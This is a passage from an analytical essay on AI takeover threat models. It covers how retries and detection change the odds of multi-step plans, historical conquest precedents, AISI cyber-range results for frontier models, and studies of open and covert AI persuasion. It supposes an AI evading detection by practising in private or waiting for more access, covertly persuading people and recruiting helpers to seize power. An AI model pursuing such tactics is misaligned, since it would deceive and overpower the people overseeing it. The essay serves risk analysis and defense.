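Failures can also alert defenders. If they notice every failed attempt and stop the agent, retries don't help and the chance of success is back to 36%. With one retry per step, the chance is 59% if they notice half of the failures and 86% if they notice a tenth.

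Defenders with AI of their own can lower the agent's success rate per attempt and notice more of its failures. Suppose they reduce the success rate from 95% to 90% and notice half of the failures instead of a tenth. With one retry per step, the plan's chance of success falls from 86% to 32%. Small improvements in defense at each step have a large effect on a long plan because the steps' chances of success multiply.

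People can discover a plan even if every step succeeds. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each of 20 successful steps, they notice at least one 64% of the time. An agent can avoid some of this risk by choosing a shorter plan, practicing where nobody is watching, or waiting until people have given it more access. It can easily practice on software in private, but it usually can't rehearse a public action this way.

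Defenders' odds look worse over many attempts. If each takeover attempt has only a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds, and one may be enough if the result is permanent. But people would learn from early failures, as long as they recognized them as attempts.

### What the conquistadors had

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offers historical evidence that a small group can take over a much larger society without being stronger than everyone else combined. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

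His account of the conquest of Mexico is a story of recovery from a near disaster. Hernán Cortés and his men had to fight their way out of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, by night, with heavy losses. They found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling, and built an alliance from there. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo gives these figures:

| | Cortés and his allies | Aztecs |
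|---|---|---|
| Warriors | 80,000 to 200,000 allies and about 1,000 Spaniards | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | None |

Nobody would call this an optimal campaign. It succeeded because Cortés survived his first failure and got a second attempt.

The main objection is that one could equally describe the conquest as a rebellion by the Aztecs' subjects and enemies with Spanish help, since Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking force. The allies lost too, because the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, which is a bad precedent for any government that hopes to use a powerful AI against its rivals.

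Another objection is that the Spanish won because of smallpox. The epidemic killed people on all sides, but it wrecked the Aztec chain of command, and Cortés hadn't planned it. Kokotajlo accepted that conquest may require some such disarray, but replied that it is common enough for an aspiring conqueror to wait for. After reading more history, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

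This objection applies less to his third case. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period, and people in that region had long lived with the diseases the Portuguese carried. However, he gained control of trade routes rather than whole empires.

People write more about successful conquests than failed ones. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. The precedents show that an adequate plan can be enough for a small force, but not how often it is. The Aztecs had also never met an enemy like Cortés, whereas people build the AI systems in question and can test them before using them.

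### When a near miss is worthless

Some steps have no partial credit. Breaking a sound cipher is one, so an agent would have to find a way around it instead.

Inventing a new technology without experiments may be another such step. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI, and a commenter asks whether intelligence still comes down to trying out possible answers. The author accepts that even a superintelligence might need trial and error to develop something like nanotechnology, but expects it to need far fewer trials than people would. Engineers designed engines and computer chips without testing every possible arrangement of parts, and machine learning already reduces the number of experiments needed in drug and materials research.

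Suppose one candidate design in 1,000 works. A team testing candidates at random needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding one that works. If a better model of the physics lets the team choose candidates of which one in ten works, it needs only 29 trials. At one trial a week, the search falls from 58 years to about seven months. A 95% chance of success on the first trial would require a far more accurate model, one whose chosen candidates work 95% of the time.

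Needing fewer trials is a large practical advantage, but every trial takes time and materials and gives people a chance to notice, so the difference between 29 trials and one matters for safety. One commenter thinks that the harder a takeover would be, the easier it is to control the AI until alignment research catches up. The author replies that showing a one-shot plan to be impossible does little to keep people alive if the AI can try several times.

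### Breaking into a hardened network

Cyberattacks are the best current test of multi-step plans, because evaluators can build a simulated network and count the steps. An attack on one such network at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, takes 32 steps. AISI reports that in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would imply a 96.3% chance of completing each step, including any retries.

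On December 1, 2026, AISI announced results for Zero Energy, a harder network modeled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models found a way in on every completed run without human help, although nobody had deliberately left one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never found one.

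GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). All 12 succeeded, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 78%. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

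That is strong evidence that AI can carry out long plans against fixed obstacles. It is much weaker evidence about how AI would do against an active opponent, because the network had automated protection software but no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. The models therefore lost little more than time when an attempt failed, as in the table's columns with retries. In a company with a good security team, 15 hours might be long enough for someone to notice the intrusion.

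Zorz lists further caveats from AISI's report. The models ran without their usual safeguards, the network was small and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

The models are further from a perfect score on other tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on scenarios that require recovering from failures, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On another set of challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones.

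Any fixed estimate of reliability soon goes out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models improved faster than that, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Defenders can buy the same models. For a few hundred dollars, a company could have one search its network for weaknesses before an attacker does, and the company has the advantage of knowing its own systems. But it must then fix what the model finds, while an attacker needs only one open route. AISI's test had no AI on the defending side, so it can't show which side would win if both used AI.

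### Persuasion in the open and in secret

Researchers have directly compared AI with trained people at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had participants rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The table shows how much each persuader changed opinions, compared with a chat about something else.

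| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

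The AI won by quantity, writing about 294 words per reply in under a second while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, whether or not the claims were true. So the AI beat the debaters by delivering arguments of about the same quality faster, not by finding an ideal argument they had missed, as one would expect from the distinction between adequate and optimal plans.

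This contradicts the view that AI has little room to outdo trained persuaders, at least in text. But Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests. In the closest test, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Giving pennies to a good cause is a small sacrifice, so the prediction remains largely untested.

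Five to ten months later, the effects on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders.

An AI working against people would often have to hide its purpose, and that makes persuasion much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this covert persuasion moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

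The covert chatbot found a chance to raise the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. The rest mostly saw a passing remark rather than a sustained argument. Yet users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Arguing more often or more forcefully would probably have had a larger effect, but it would also have been easier to notice. The same trade-off limits retries in a long plan.

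Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could persuade people more effectively than their experiment did, because they told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't train the model to be more persuasive. But they chose an issue on which people's views should be easy to change, so covert persuasion might be even less effective on a more divisive one.

Both experiments measure average effects on large groups, which matter more for winning an election than for a plan that depends on a few people. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to Hackenburg's AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. If five such people each had an independent 48% chance of changing their minds, there would be a 96% chance that at least one did. But the participants were changing their opinion of a policy, not agreeing to help an AI seize power. If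 an AI tried to recruit five people for that, any of them could report the conversation.
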